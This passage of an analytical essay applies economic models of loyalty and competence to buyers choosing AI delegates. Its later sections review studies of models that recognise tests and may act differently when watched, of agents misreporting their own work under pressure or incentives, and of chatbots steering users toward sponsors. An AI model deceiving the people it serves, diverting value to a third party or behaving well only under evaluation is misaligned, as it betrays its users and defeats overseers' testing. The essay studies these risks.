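Suppose *p* = 0.4. A mediocre vizier, who cannot tell strong challengers from weak ones, would make 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A competent vizier joins only strong challengers and makes 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average. The two viziers want the same things, and the competent one is less loyal only because he can tell when betrayal will benefit him.

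Now suppose the ruler values staying in power at 100, and values a competent vizier's other work at 15 more than a mediocre one's. A secure ruler with *p* = 0.1 expects to lose 10 through betrayal and gain 15 through better work, so he hires the competent vizier. A weak ruler with *p* = 0.4 expects to lose 40 and hires the mediocre one. A ruler's choice changes at *p* = 0.15. Above *p* = 2/3, even the mediocre vizier would join every plot, so a ruler that weak cannot secure loyalty by hiring a less competent vizier.

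Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem in this example, because a vizier who can identify strong challengers never joins a plot that fails. Rewards are unreliable too, because no court can make a ruler keep a promise. In a later dynamic model, Egorov and Sonin add repression, which reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, so the ruler puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. Gehlbach describes a related paper in progress with Luo and Pantoja, in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler himself.

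*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gives a different reason for the same trade-off. In each period of its model, a dictator hires a competent or an incompetent subordinate for a task such as running economic policy. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. After the dictator falls, a successor may hire a subordinate who is out of work.

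Suppose a job is worth 50, and a successor would hire the competent subordinate with probability 0.6 and the incompetent one with probability 0.1. If the dictator falls, the competent subordinate loses an expected 20 and the incompetent one loses an expected 45, so the incompetent one has more reason to protect the dictator. In the full model, Zakharov finds that less competent subordinates are more loyal, and that dictators who value economic performance hire more competent people and have shorter tenures. Dictators who care more about the future hire incompetent subordinates more often.

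These models are only a loose guide to hiring delegates. In both, mediocrity makes a subordinate more loyal, so competence and loyalty are negatively correlated. Nothing ensures this in the delegate market, where an unskilled delegate may also work for a sponsor. At *r* = +0.6, 80% of the unskilled delegates are disloyal, so a buyer who chose one for its mediocrity would usually get a delegate that is both unskilled and disloyal.

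A ruler can also lose everything to a disloyal vizier, while the buyer in the base example still gets 60 from a disloyal skilled delegate. A larger purchase wouldn't change the buyer's choice as long as all the values and prices grew in proportion. Courts can enforce a vendor's guarantee even after a betrayal has succeeded, but a fallen ruler has no way to enforce one.

Outside options also work differently for an AI delegate, because its vendor serves many buyers at once. A skilled vendor may be able to replace a lost customer easily, as Zakharov's competent subordinate finds another employer. But if the diversion becomes public, a vendor with many customers has more to lose than one with few.

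### Looking skilled and looking ethical

Employees may also want to seem both able and honest to their employers, but acting in a way that suggests one trait can make employers doubt the other. *The Equilibrium Value of Employee Ethics* (Daley and Gervais, 2018), a preliminary paper that omits some proofs, models this conflict. An employee privately learns whether a project is good or bad and decides whether to go ahead. Good projects are equally likely to succeed whoever runs them. Bad projects succeed more often under a skilled employee, but still not often enough to cover their cost.

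Ethical employees go ahead only with good projects. Strategic employees care about their future pay, which depends on the employer's estimate of their skill and ethics. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded, failed or never started. Dropping a project makes an employee look ethical, because ethical employees drop every bad one, but it also gives up a chance to show skill.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to illustrative numbers. Half of the projects are good and succeed 80% of the time. Bad ones succeed 40% of the time under skilled employees and never under unskilled ones. Half of the employees are skilled and half are ethical, with no correlation between the two traits. Future pay is 100 for an employee known to be ethical, skilled or both, and zero for one known to be neither. Skilled strategic employees then go ahead with every bad project, and unskilled strategic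 ones with a quarter of them.

| What the employer sees | Chance of being ethical | Chance of being skilled | Expected future pay | Correlation between skill and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 44% | 56% | 78 | −0.10 |
| Failure | 24% | 61% | 73 | −0.12 |
| Dropped project | 73% | 36% | 73 | +0.46 |

Daley and Gervais find that skilled employees cheat more because they are more likely to rescue a bad project, which hides the fact that they should have dropped it. Skilled strategic employees take so many bad projects that a failed project raises an employee's reputation for skill from 50% to 61%. Unskilled employees more often protect their reputation for ethics, so the presence of ethical colleagues disciplines them more than it disciplines skilled employees.

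The last column matters to anyone who estimates *r* from past results. Skill and ethics start out uncorrelated in this model, but employees' choices create a negative correlation among the projects that go ahead and a positive one among those that don't. A delegate faces a similar choice between closing a deal and advising the buyer to wait. A buyer who studied only completed deals could conclude that skilled delegates tend to be disloyal, even if the traits were uncorrelated among all the delegates the buyer could have hired.

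Strategic employees cheat only if employers value someone known to be skilled and unethical more than an employee of average skill and ethics (100 versus 75 in the example). Everyone behaving honestly is also an equilibrium, but it disappears if employees get even a tiny private benefit from going ahead, such as a small commission on each completed deal. If employers value ethics so highly that the average employee is worth more, honest behaviour is the only equilibrium.

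Employers may try to limit the damage by giving skilled but unethical employees jobs in which ethics matter less. Daley and Gervais find that this can encourage cheating. The more these jobs differ from those in which ethics matter more, the more employers will pay for skill without ethics, and the more often unskilled strategic employees take bad projects to look skilled. A buyer who paid well for skill in narrowly limited tasks might likewise encourage vendors to favour skill over loyalty.

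### Commissions that rise as detection improves

The four-type example treats side income as fixed, but a sponsor can change what it pays. *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors* (Gervais and Thanassoulis, 2025) models ethical and opportunistic advisers who direct clients to either a standard product or a specialised fund. Clients don't know which product is best for them, but they can see whether an adviser has a record of misconduct and pay more for advisers with a clean record. The fund can offer commissions to advisers who send it clients.

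Better detection does not reduce misconduct at first. It makes a clean record more informative, so clients pay more for advisers who have one, and young advisers have more reason to behave. The fund then raises its commission just enough that they still send it unsuitable clients. Misconduct falls only once detection is so good that the commissions become too expensive for the fund, partly because it also pays them to advisers whose clients need its product.

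The same thing could happen with the scanner lease. Suppose the lessor gains 40 from the diversion but currently pays the delegate's vendor only 20. With an outcome guarantee of 100, a conduct guarantee above 225 would make a commission of 20 unprofitable for the vendor. The lessor could then raise the commission to as much as 40, so the diversion would stop only when the conduct guarantee exceeded 475. Between 225 and 475, raising the conduct guarantee would reduce the lessor's profit without protecting the practice.

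When commissions are high, a clean record is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because the adviser may have cheated without being caught. Gervais and Thanassoulis find that opportunistic advisers become more likely to cheat as their careers progress. The prospect of high pay later keeps some honest when they are young, but that incentive weakens as retirement approaches. A buyer of delegates therefore has reason not to treat a vendor's long experience as proof of loyalty.

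### AI models that recognise tests

A buyer might try to test loyalty before hiring by giving the delegate a chance to serve someone else. The result is useful only if the delegate would behave the same way in a real job. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, and several studies suggest that more capable models have more of it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models, using a collection of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model which records came from tests. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest:

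| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Research on model size supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in the model families it studied, larger models were better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models relied mostly on the format of a prompt, while models approaching 12 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, reasoned more about the test itself.

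Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would act on that knowledge. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without a prompt. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble the work a given vendor's delegates do.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*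 (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

An invented example shows how much depends on whether delegates behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a disloyal delegate fails 60% of the loyalty tests it doesn't recognise, and a loyal one never fails. Skilled delegates recognise 80% of tests and unskilled ones recognise 30%. Half of each group is disloyal.

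| Effect of recognising the test | Chance that a skilled delegate that passes is disloyal | Chance that an unskilled delegate that passes is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| Disloyal delegates always behave | 47% | 37% |

If recognising a test does not change how disloyal delegates behave, the test is equally informative for both groups. If they behave well whenever they recognise a test, passing it lowers the chance that a skilled delegate is disloyal only from 50% to 47%, so the test is least informative about the delegates that could divert the most.

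Recognising a test could also make a skilled delegate fail it, even if the delegate would be loyal in real work. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no consequences. Auditing completed jobs avoids both errors, because the delegate was handling a real deal, but the buyer gets the result only after hiring the delegate.

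## Does a higher price attract more loyal agents?

When a buyer can't test for loyalty, offering a higher price usually won't keep disloyal vendors out. Side income covers part of their costs, so a price that satisfies a loyal vendor usually satisfies them too. Studies of human work describe the opposite pattern, in which people who care about a job will sometimes do it for less, so higher pay can draw in applicants who care less.

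### Why disloyal vendors can charge less

The lowest price a vendor will accept is its running cost minus its side income. That is −20 for the skilled-disloyal vendor, −5 for the unskilled-disloyal one, 10 for the unskilled-loyal one and 20 for the skilled-loyal one. A negative price means the vendor would pay to get the job. The skilled-disloyal vendor would pay the dental practice up to 20 to handle its scanner lease, because the lessor's commission is worth 40 and the running cost is 20. It can therefore underbid every other vendor. The skilled-loyal vendor, which the buyer most wants, is the last to enter as the price rises.

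At a price of 0, only the two disloyal types accept. At 15, the unskilled-loyal vendors, who make up (1 − *r*)/4 of the market, also accept. The three types together make up (3 − *r*)/4 of the market, so the loyal share of vendors who accept is (1 − *r*)/(3 − *r*). At 20, everyone accepts and the loyal share is one half.

| Price | Loyal share at *r* = −0.6 | Loyal share at *r* = 0 | Loyal share at *r* = +0.6 |
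|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A higher price attracts more loyal vendors, but it can't raise their share of the pool above their share of the market. Paying 30 or 100 would only make every vendor richer. The price matters most when skill and loyalty are positively correlated, because most of the loyal vendors are then skilled, and skilled vendors stay away until the price reaches 20.

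A buyer who can also see skill benefits more from a higher price. When the price rises from 15 to 20, the loyal share of skilled delegates on offer jumps from zero to (1 + *r*)/2, its level in the whole market.

A buyer who can't observe skill or loyalty should not pay more to attract vendors with both traits if such vendors are rare enough. Suppose the buyer meets one vendor and makes a single offer. At a correlation of *r* = −0.6, the buyer gains 43.5 on average by offering 10 and 42.5 by offering 20. The higher offer would attract the 10% of vendors that are skilled and loyal, but the buyer would also pay 10 more to all the others. The two offers are equally good at *r* ≈ −0.56, and above that correlation the buyer should offer 20.

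### When taking the lowest bid is a mistake

Many organisations buy services by inviting bids and taking the lowest. If four vendors bid for the dental practice's job, a loyal one wins only if all four are loyal, which happens one time in 16. Choosing at random would get the practice a loyal vendor half the time.

Economists have studied this problem in procurement, where a supplier may be cheap because it uses poor materials. In an early draft of *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1992) note that when sellers privately know their quality, auctions typically deliver the lowest quality on offer. In the published version, Manelli and Vincent (1995) work out when an auction is still the best method and when the buyer should instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers one at a time, in a set order.

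Ideally, the buyer would favour the better and more expensive sellers, but sellers' incentives make this impossible. Suppose one seller has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 5. The buyer can set only each seller's chance of winning, *P*, and average payment, *T*. For the cheap seller (1) not to imitate the expensive one (2), and vice versa, the terms must satisfy

*T*₁ − 2*P*₁ ≥ *T*₂ − 2*P*₂ and *T*₂ − 5*P*₂ ≥ *T*₁ − 5*P*₁.

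Adding these conditions gives 3(*P*₁ − *P*₂) ≥ 0, so the cheap seller must be at least as likely to win as the expensive one. The most the buyer can do for quality is to give every seller the same chance.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how fast quality rises with cost. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates Manelli and Vincent's model with sellers whose costs *q* lie between 0 and 1 and a buyer who values a seller's product at *v*(*q*). The buyer's *virtual surplus* from a seller is

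*v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*),

where *F*(*q*) is the share of sellers with costs below *q* and *f*(*q*) is the density of sellers at *q*. The last term is the rent that buying from this seller forces the buyer to leave to cheaper ones. If virtual surplus falls as cost rises, the best mechanism is an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, with a ceiling on bids. If virtual surplus rises with cost, the buyer should choose a seller at random and pay a price that every seller would accept.

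If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the last term equals *q*, so virtual surplus is *v*(*q*) − 2*q*. Random choice is therefore best when value rises by more than two units for each extra unit of cost. The next table compares two illustrative cases, each with two sellers whose products are worth 1.5 on average.

| Value of the product, *v*(*q*) | Average gain from taking the lowest bid | Average gain from paying a random seller 1 |
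|---|---|---|
| 1 + *q* | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3*q* | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the second case, extra competition makes the auction worse for the buyer. Adding a third bidder lowers the price but lowers the winner's quality more, so the buyer's gain drops from 0.33 to 0.25.

The buyer can also limit competition without abolishing it. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) studies an auction with a floor price. Sellers may not bid below the floor, and if several bid the floor, the buyer picks one of them at random and pays that price. In the paper's example, two suppliers have costs *c* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the buyer values the product at 4*c* − 2*c*², so quality rises with cost, and fastest among the lowest-cost suppliers. After paying the supplier, the buyer gains about 0.33 on average from either an ordinary auction or a random choice, and about 0.37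 from an auction with a floor of 0.75.

A floor suits markets where the cheapest suppliers are the main worry, but in one of Zhang's examples quality rises fastest at the expensive end. A product's reliability improves with its cost *q*, and the buyer values the product at 1/(1.33 − *q*). The best auction for two sellers then allows only bids between 0 and 0.346, or a bid of exactly 1. Sellers with costs between 0.346 and 1 all bid 1 and have the same chance of winning. The buyer gains 0.448, compared with 0.413 from an ordinary auction and 0.394 from choosing a seller at random.

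Instead of setting a floor price, public buyers often reject suspiciously low bids. Some rules automatically discard the lowest and highest bids. Lopomo and colleagues explain that all bidders can then settle on the same high price, because anyone who bids more or less is disqualified. A disloyal vendor could also avoid rejection by raising its bid. A floor price doesn't exclude that vendor either, and only removes the advantage it gets from being cheap.

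Some evidence suggests that the problem matters in practice. Lopomo and colleagues cite Decarolis, who found that Italian government contracts had fewer delays and cost overruns under a rule that chose winners almost at random than in auctions won by the lowest bidder. They estimate that a floor price in those lowest-bid auctions would have brought the government a worthwhile gain, based on assumptions about how much it values quality.

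### Is a free delegate a bad deal?

In the running example, the lowest bidder may be disloyal and still not be a bad deal. A skilled-disloyal delegate is worth 40 less to the buyer than a skilled-loyal one, but its vendor can also charge 40 less. If two such vendors competed and could pay the buyer for the job, they would drive the price down to −20. The buyer would then recover everything the delegate diverted, as with the ideal contracts that unlimited liability allows.

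Vendors rarely pay their customers, so competition is likely to stop at a price of zero. The buyer then gains 60 from a free skilled-disloyal delegate and 45 from a free unskilled-disloyal one, or 52.5 − 7.5*r* on average if the buyer picks among free delegates at random. A buyer who instead pays 20 to a vendor chosen at random from the whole market gains 46.25 + 6.25*r* on average. The free delegate is the better choice unless *r* is above about +0.45, even though it is certain to be disloyal.

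This depends on the assumption that diversion destroys no value. Suppose the skilled-disloyal delegate costs the buyer 80 but earns its vendor only 40, because the lessor pays just half of its extra profit as commission. The vendor can still bid −20, but the delegate is now worth only 20 to the buyer. At *r* = 0, the buyer gains an average of 32.5 from free delegates and 36.25 from paying 20 for a random vendor. The low bid is now a trap of the kind Manelli and Vincent describe, because the vendor's discount no longer makes up for the buyer's loss from diversion.

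Outside the example, a free delegate is not necessarily disloyal. A vendor may price below cost to win customers and charge them more later, or it may use the delegate to sell something else. The buyer can still learn something by asking how the vendor covers its running costs, because if the price is below those costs, the rest of the money comes from somewhere other than the buyer.

### When loyal workers accept less

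For human workers, the lowest acceptable wage can depend on loyalty in the opposite way. A nurse who finds the work meaningful may accept a lower salary than an equally able nurse who doesn't. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2014) models a firm with a social mission and an ordinary firm competing for a worker. For many parameter values, the motivated worker earns less at the firm with the mission than at the ordinary firm, while supplying more effort.

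If loyal vendors behaved like such workers, the earlier results would reverse. Suppose there were no side income, and every loyal vendor would accept 15 less than its running cost to serve the buyer. The lowest acceptable prices would be −5 for the unskilled-loyal vendor, 5 for the skilled-loyal one, 10 for the unskilled-disloyal one and 20 for the skilled-disloyal one. At a price of 5, the whole pool would be loyal. At 10, the loyal share would fall to 2/(3 + *r*), or 67% when the traits are uncorrelated, and at 20 it would be one half. Raising the price above 5 would never increase the loyal share.

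Whether higher pay also changes the average ability of workers depends on the correlation between ability and motivation. Barigozzi, Burani and Raggi (2014), in *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation*, study a sector, such as nursing or politics, that pays everyone the same wage. A worker joins if

wage + value of the work to the worker ≥ pay available elsewhere.

The lowest wage a worker will accept is what they could earn elsewhere minus their motivation, which is the value they place on the work. More able workers are therefore harder to attract, because they can earn more elsewhere, while more motivated workers are easier to attract.

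Suppose three workers of low, middle and high ability could earn 10, 20 and 30 elsewhere. The table shows the effect of raising the wage under three patterns of motivation, each listed from low to high ability.

| Motivation | Lowest acceptable wage | Workers attracted by a higher wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0, 15, 30 | More able, less motivated |
| 0, 4, 8 | 10, 16, 22 | More able, more motivated |
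| 0, 15, 30 | 10, 5, 0 | Less able, less motivated |

The first row shows the familiar trade-off. Motivation falls with ability, so abler workers require a higher wage both because they can earn more elsewhere and because they are less motivated. In the other two rows, motivation rises with ability, which lowers the wage abler workers will accept, while their better outside pay raises it. If outside pay rises faster with ability than motivation does, the best workers enter last, and a higher wage improves the pool on both traits. If motivation rises faster, the best workers enter first, and a higher wage makes the pool worse on both.

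The last two cases need a positive correlation because the workers who join later in each case are either better on both traits or worse on both. With a negative correlation, later joiners who are more able are less motivated. When the correlation is positive but imperfect, Barigozzi and colleagues find that either unusual case can occur but neither has to. A steep rise in outside pay makes the second case more likely, and a shallow one makes the third more likely.

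They also give a simple argument for why workers' average ability can fall as the wage rises. At a high enough wage, everyone joins, so average ability equals the population average. If the workers who join at some lower wage are more able than that, average ability must fall somewhere between the two wages. The published version, *Productivity crowding-out in labor markets with motivated workers* (Barigozzi, Burani and Raggi, 2018), emphasises this effect on ability, which earlier theory had not analysed.

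The evidence for a positive correlation is weaker. Barigozzi and colleagues report that, among employees of Italian social cooperatives surveyed in 2007, those who seemed more motivated tended to earn larger bonuses, which they use as a sign of productivity. But the survey covered only people who had already accepted the job, and that selection alone can create a correlation. Able workers give up more outside pay to join, so those who do join tend to be highly motivated, even if the two traits are unrelated in the wider population.

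### What happened when employers offered more

Two field experiments tested whether a better offer drives away motivated applicants. In 2011, Mexico's government recruited community development agents for 167 of its poorest municipalities. The programme randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites a monthly salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). Applicants took exams that measured intelligence, personality, integrity and motivation for public service.

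The higher salary drew 26% more applications. Those applicants were more intelligent on average, had earned more in other jobs and showed stronger motivation for public service. The programme also filled more of its vacancies, because 35% more of the candidates it selected took a job. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that better pay attracted ability at the expense of motivation.

Their own model does not guarantee this result. If ability and motivation are independent, a higher wage raises average ability but lowers average motivation. It raises both if the two traits are positively correlated and a worker's market value rises by more than one unit for each unit of motivation. This is the second case in the table above, and Barigozzi and colleagues interpret the Mexican result this way. However, the correlation is inferred from the result it is supposed to explain. The model also assumes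 that all applicants expect the same chance of a job, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that other patterns are possible if they don't.

The second experiment, in Zambia, varied the job advertisement but not the pay. In 2010, the Ministry of Health was creating a new position for community health workers. Bandiera, one of the researchers, recalled in the American Economic Association article *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?* that a ministry official wanted to know what would happen if the job offered a career. The advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The study covered 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the fieldwork.

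The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less *prosocial* (motivated to help others), as critics of career incentives would expect. But *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found this trade-off between talent and prosociality only among less talented applicants. The additional applicants at the top were more talented and just as prosocial, and they were the ones the ministry hired.

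A less motivated pool of applicants can still produce better hires. Suppose an employer has two applicants, each with an ability of 6 and a motivation of 8. A career advertisement attracts two more with an ability of 3 and a motivation of 2, and two with an ability of 9 and a motivation of 8. Average motivation falls from 8 to 6. But if the employer hires the two ablest applicants, their ability is 9 instead of 6, and their motivation is still 8.

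The workers recruited through career advertisements also did more on the job. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, a 2015 draft by Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, reports 29% more household visits and twice as many community meetings. The 2020 article reports better health outcomes, including a 25% decrease in child malnutrition. Wintrup (2021) criticised the trial as an example of how randomised experiments can do harm, and Ashraf and colleagues replied that the critique rested on misunderstandings.

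Evidence from politics is less encouraging. Barigozzi and colleagues cite Fisman and co-authors' study of the European Parliament, which began paying all its members the same salary in 2009. The study found that doubling salaries reduced the probability that an elected member had attended one of the world's top 500 universities by 14 percent. They also cite Merlo and co-authors' work on Italy's national parliament, where members' real income grew by 3.8 percent a year between 1985 and 2004 while new members became less educated. But studies of local government in Italy and Brazil found that higher pay attracted more educated candidates.

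These mixed results could have several explanations. The relation between ability and motivation may vary by occupation, as Barigozzi and colleagues suggest. The offers also differed, and a career attracts people for different reasons than a salary does. Applicants may treat the wage as information about the job, a possibility that Dal Bó and colleagues consider in an extension of their model. The Mexican result describes everyone who applied, while the Zambian hires came from the top of the pool. The political studies measure who won elections, which depends on parties and voters as well as on who wanted the job. They also lack random assignment, so pay may have had little to do with the lower education of Italy's members.

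### Which force applies to AI delegates

A loyal vendor enters the market at a lower price than an equally skilled disloyal one only if the discount it will accept for the sake of serving the buyer exceeds the disloyal vendor's side income. For skilled vendors in the running example, that discount would have to exceed 40, which is twice the running cost. Even if the loyal vendor gave its delegate away, the disloyal vendor would still undercut it by 20.

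A motivated nurse may accept lower pay, but software has no evident equivalent of this discount. A delegate receives no wage and gives up no better-paid job, and its vendor pays for the computing whether or not the delegate is loyal. A non-profit or customer-owned vendor might charge less out of commitment to its buyers, and any vendor might accept a lower price now to build a reputation for loyalty. Both are discounts in the model's sense, but they depend on the vendor's aims and finances, so a buyer can't assume that every loyal delegate will be sold at a discount.

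Side income has a clearer source, since sponsors already pay to influence what people buy. Experiments such as Salvi and colleagues' study of sponsored e-books show that an AI model can exert that influence. The amounts in the running example are invented, but the order in which equally skilled vendors enter does not depend on them. With no discount for loyalty, even a side income of 1 lets the disloyal vendor accept a lower price than the loyal one.

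The size of the side income affects the comparison between skilled and unskilled vendors. If the skilled-disloyal vendor earned only 5 on the side, its lowest price would be 15, above the unskilled-loyal vendor's 10. A buyer offering 12 would then attract only unskilled delegates, so the loyal share of the pool would be (1 − *r*)/2.

For AI delegates, the evidence favours the first force. A very low price is a reason to suspect disloyalty, but a high price is not a sign of loyalty, because disloyal vendors will charge it too. The encouraging results from Mexico and Zambia apply only partly. They suggest that a better offer can improve the pool of applicants when good traits go together, and a buyer who can observe skill benefits in the same way when *r* is positive. But neither experiment involved applicants whom a third party would pay to betray their employer.

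A high price could also improve a vendor's behaviour if the vendor risks losing that payment. Under the full-refund contract described earlier, diversion raises a skilled vendor's chance of owing a refund from 6.9% to 16.3%. A skilled vendor that can choose to stop diverting will therefore give up 40 in side income only if the price is above about 425, which is more than four times what the best delegate is worth to the buyer.

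## Are more capable AI agents more or less loyal?

So far, the correlation *r* between competence and loyalty has been an assumption. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure the two traits separately in the same delegates, in situations where somebody other than the buyer stands to gain. A single score for both traits can't distinguish a delegate that overlooks the cheaper scanner lease from one that hides it. Researchers also can't tell whom a delegate would serve when interests conflict if nobody else stands to gain in the test.

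Researchers would also have to test delegates as well as models. A delegate is a model combined with its vendor's instructions and commercial deals, so vendors can build a loyal delegate and a disloyal one from the same model. Testing a model alone can show how readily it follows a disloyal vendor's instructions, or whether it misbehaves without being asked.

Several studies from 2026 measure behaviour related to loyalty in models of different strengths. Each leaves out something a buyer would want to know.

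| What researchers measured | What it shows about loyalty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about a task | Whether an agent misreports its own work | Whether it would serve a third party |
| Sponsored recommendations | Whether a model favours a sponsor over the user | Whether skill helps it divert more, since the choice is easy |
| Recommendations based on a user's wealth | Whether an agent uses private information to steer the user | Any third party who gains |
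| Summaries of documents | Whether a model reports what a source says | Any conflict of interest |

### Deception under pressure and temptation

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both traits in the same models. It has 1,532 pairs of tasks, divided into three kinds. In tool-use tasks, an agent runs searches or downloads and reports the results. In coding tasks, it writes or repairs software and reports whether it works. In long tasks, facts change along the way, and the agent has to correct its earlier records.

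Each pair has a neutral version and an *induced* version with the same facts and tools. The induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. A response counts as deceptive only if it misrepresents something the agent had been shown, so an agent that fails and says so is not counted as deceptive. This keeps most failures of competence out of the score.

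Xu and colleagues tested nine models. The induced versions raised every model's deception rate in every kind of task, by about 42 percentage points on average. Under inducement, the average rates were 37% in coding, 51% in tool use and 87% in long tasks.

The next table compares a weaker and a stronger model from each of three developers. The numbers in brackets convert the difference to the scale of *r*. Suppose half of the delegates on offer run on the weaker model and half on the stronger one, and a delegate counts as loyal on a task if it doesn't deceive. If *h*ₛ and *h*ᵥ are the honest shares of the stronger and weaker models' responses, and *h* is the average of the two, then

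*r* = (*h*ₛ − *h*ᵥ) / (2√(*h*(1 − *h*))).

For Claude in coding, for example, *h*ₛ is 0.36 and *h*ᵥ is 0.72, so *r* is −0.36.

| Weaker → stronger model | Deception in tool use | Deception in coding | Deception in long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Terra → GPT 5.6-Sol | 45.5% → 36.8% (+0.09) | 27.3% → 31.7% (−0.05) | 84.7% → 47.8% (+0.39) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 5 | 66.6% → 36.0% (+0.31) | 28.0% → 64.4% (−0.36) | 97.1% → 83.3% (+0.23) |
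| DeepSeek V4-Flash → DeepSeek V4-Pro | 78.4% → 80.6% (−0.03) | 43.5% → 21.9% (+0.23) | 98.5% → 99.5% (−0.05) |

The stronger Claude model deceived about half as often as the weaker one in tool use, but more than twice as often in coding. The stronger GPT model also deceived less often in tool use and more often in coding, while the stronger DeepSeek model did the opposite. Three of the nine differences are small enough to be chance: GPT in coding, and DeepSeek in tool use and long tasks. In five of the other six, the stronger model deceived less often. The difference between the GPT models in tool use is also uncertain, because the tool-use and long tasks are variations on only 55 hand-written scenarios each.

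The correlation between capability and loyalty can change sign with the conditions as well as the task. In the neutral versions, GPT 5.6-Sol was more honest than Terra in all three kinds of task. In coding, for example, Sol deceived in 1.6% of cases and Terra in 11.1%. Opus 5 was slightly less honest than Haiku 4.5 in all three.

The two Claude models may behave differently for reasons other than capability, because Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation and its training also differed. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Opus 5 but from the same generation, behaves almost exactly like Opus 5, with deception rates of 36.2% in tool use and 68.1% in coding. If Sonnet 5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the table, *r* would be within 0.06 of zero in every column.

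Xu and colleagues also compared how often each model deceived with its scores on separate benchmarks of similar work. More capable models tended to deceive less under inducement in tool use, but they had a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. In long tasks, so many models deceived nearly every time that capability made little visible difference. Models with similar scores could still behave very differently. GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 48% of long tasks, while GLM 5.3-Flash, which was about as capable, deceived in 94%.

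### Rankings that don't carry over

A buyer can't safely test a few models once and then rely on the most honest one, because a model's deception rate can change greatly with the conditions. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest deception rate under neutral conditions, at 3%, but the highest under inducement, at 99.6%.

Rank correlations show how common such reversals are. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is +1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation between the nine models' neutral and induced rankings is 0.63 in coding, 0.48 in tool use and −0.10 in long tasks. The correlation between their induced rankings in tool use and in coding is −0.13. With only nine models, chance could plausibly explain any value between about −0.7 and +0.7, so these figures are imprecise. They give no evidence that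 a model's honesty in one kind of work predicts its honesty in another.

The scores also depend on another AI model, Claude Fable 5, which judged whether each response was deceptive. Human volunteers checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 97. With nine models and three kinds of task, that is an average of fewer than four judgments per combination, too few to rule out that the judge is harsher on some models than on others. Three of the nine models come from the judge's own developer.

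### Whom does a deceptive agent serve?

Deception in these tasks is not always disloyalty to the person giving the instructions. In one scenario, an agent has to download an inspection record for an aircraft maintenance case, and the download fails. The induced version adds that users can't review the files and that the agent should just return the download location. An agent that invents a location deceives whoever receives the record, but it is arguably following its instructions. A buyer of delegates needs to know instead whether the agent would deceive the buyer for someone else's benefit.

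Two other results are more relevant to side income. In tool use, incentives produced the highest deception rate of the four conditions for eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the lowest for seven. Obvious temptation could also reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues added the other three conditions to an incentive, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. A buyer who tested loyalty with a blatant bribe might therefore overestimate it, even if the delegate didn't recognise the test. Xu and colleagues ran this experiment on one model and added the conditions in a fixed order, so other models may react differently.

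### Recommendations with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle a conflict of interest. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to favour three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $699. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

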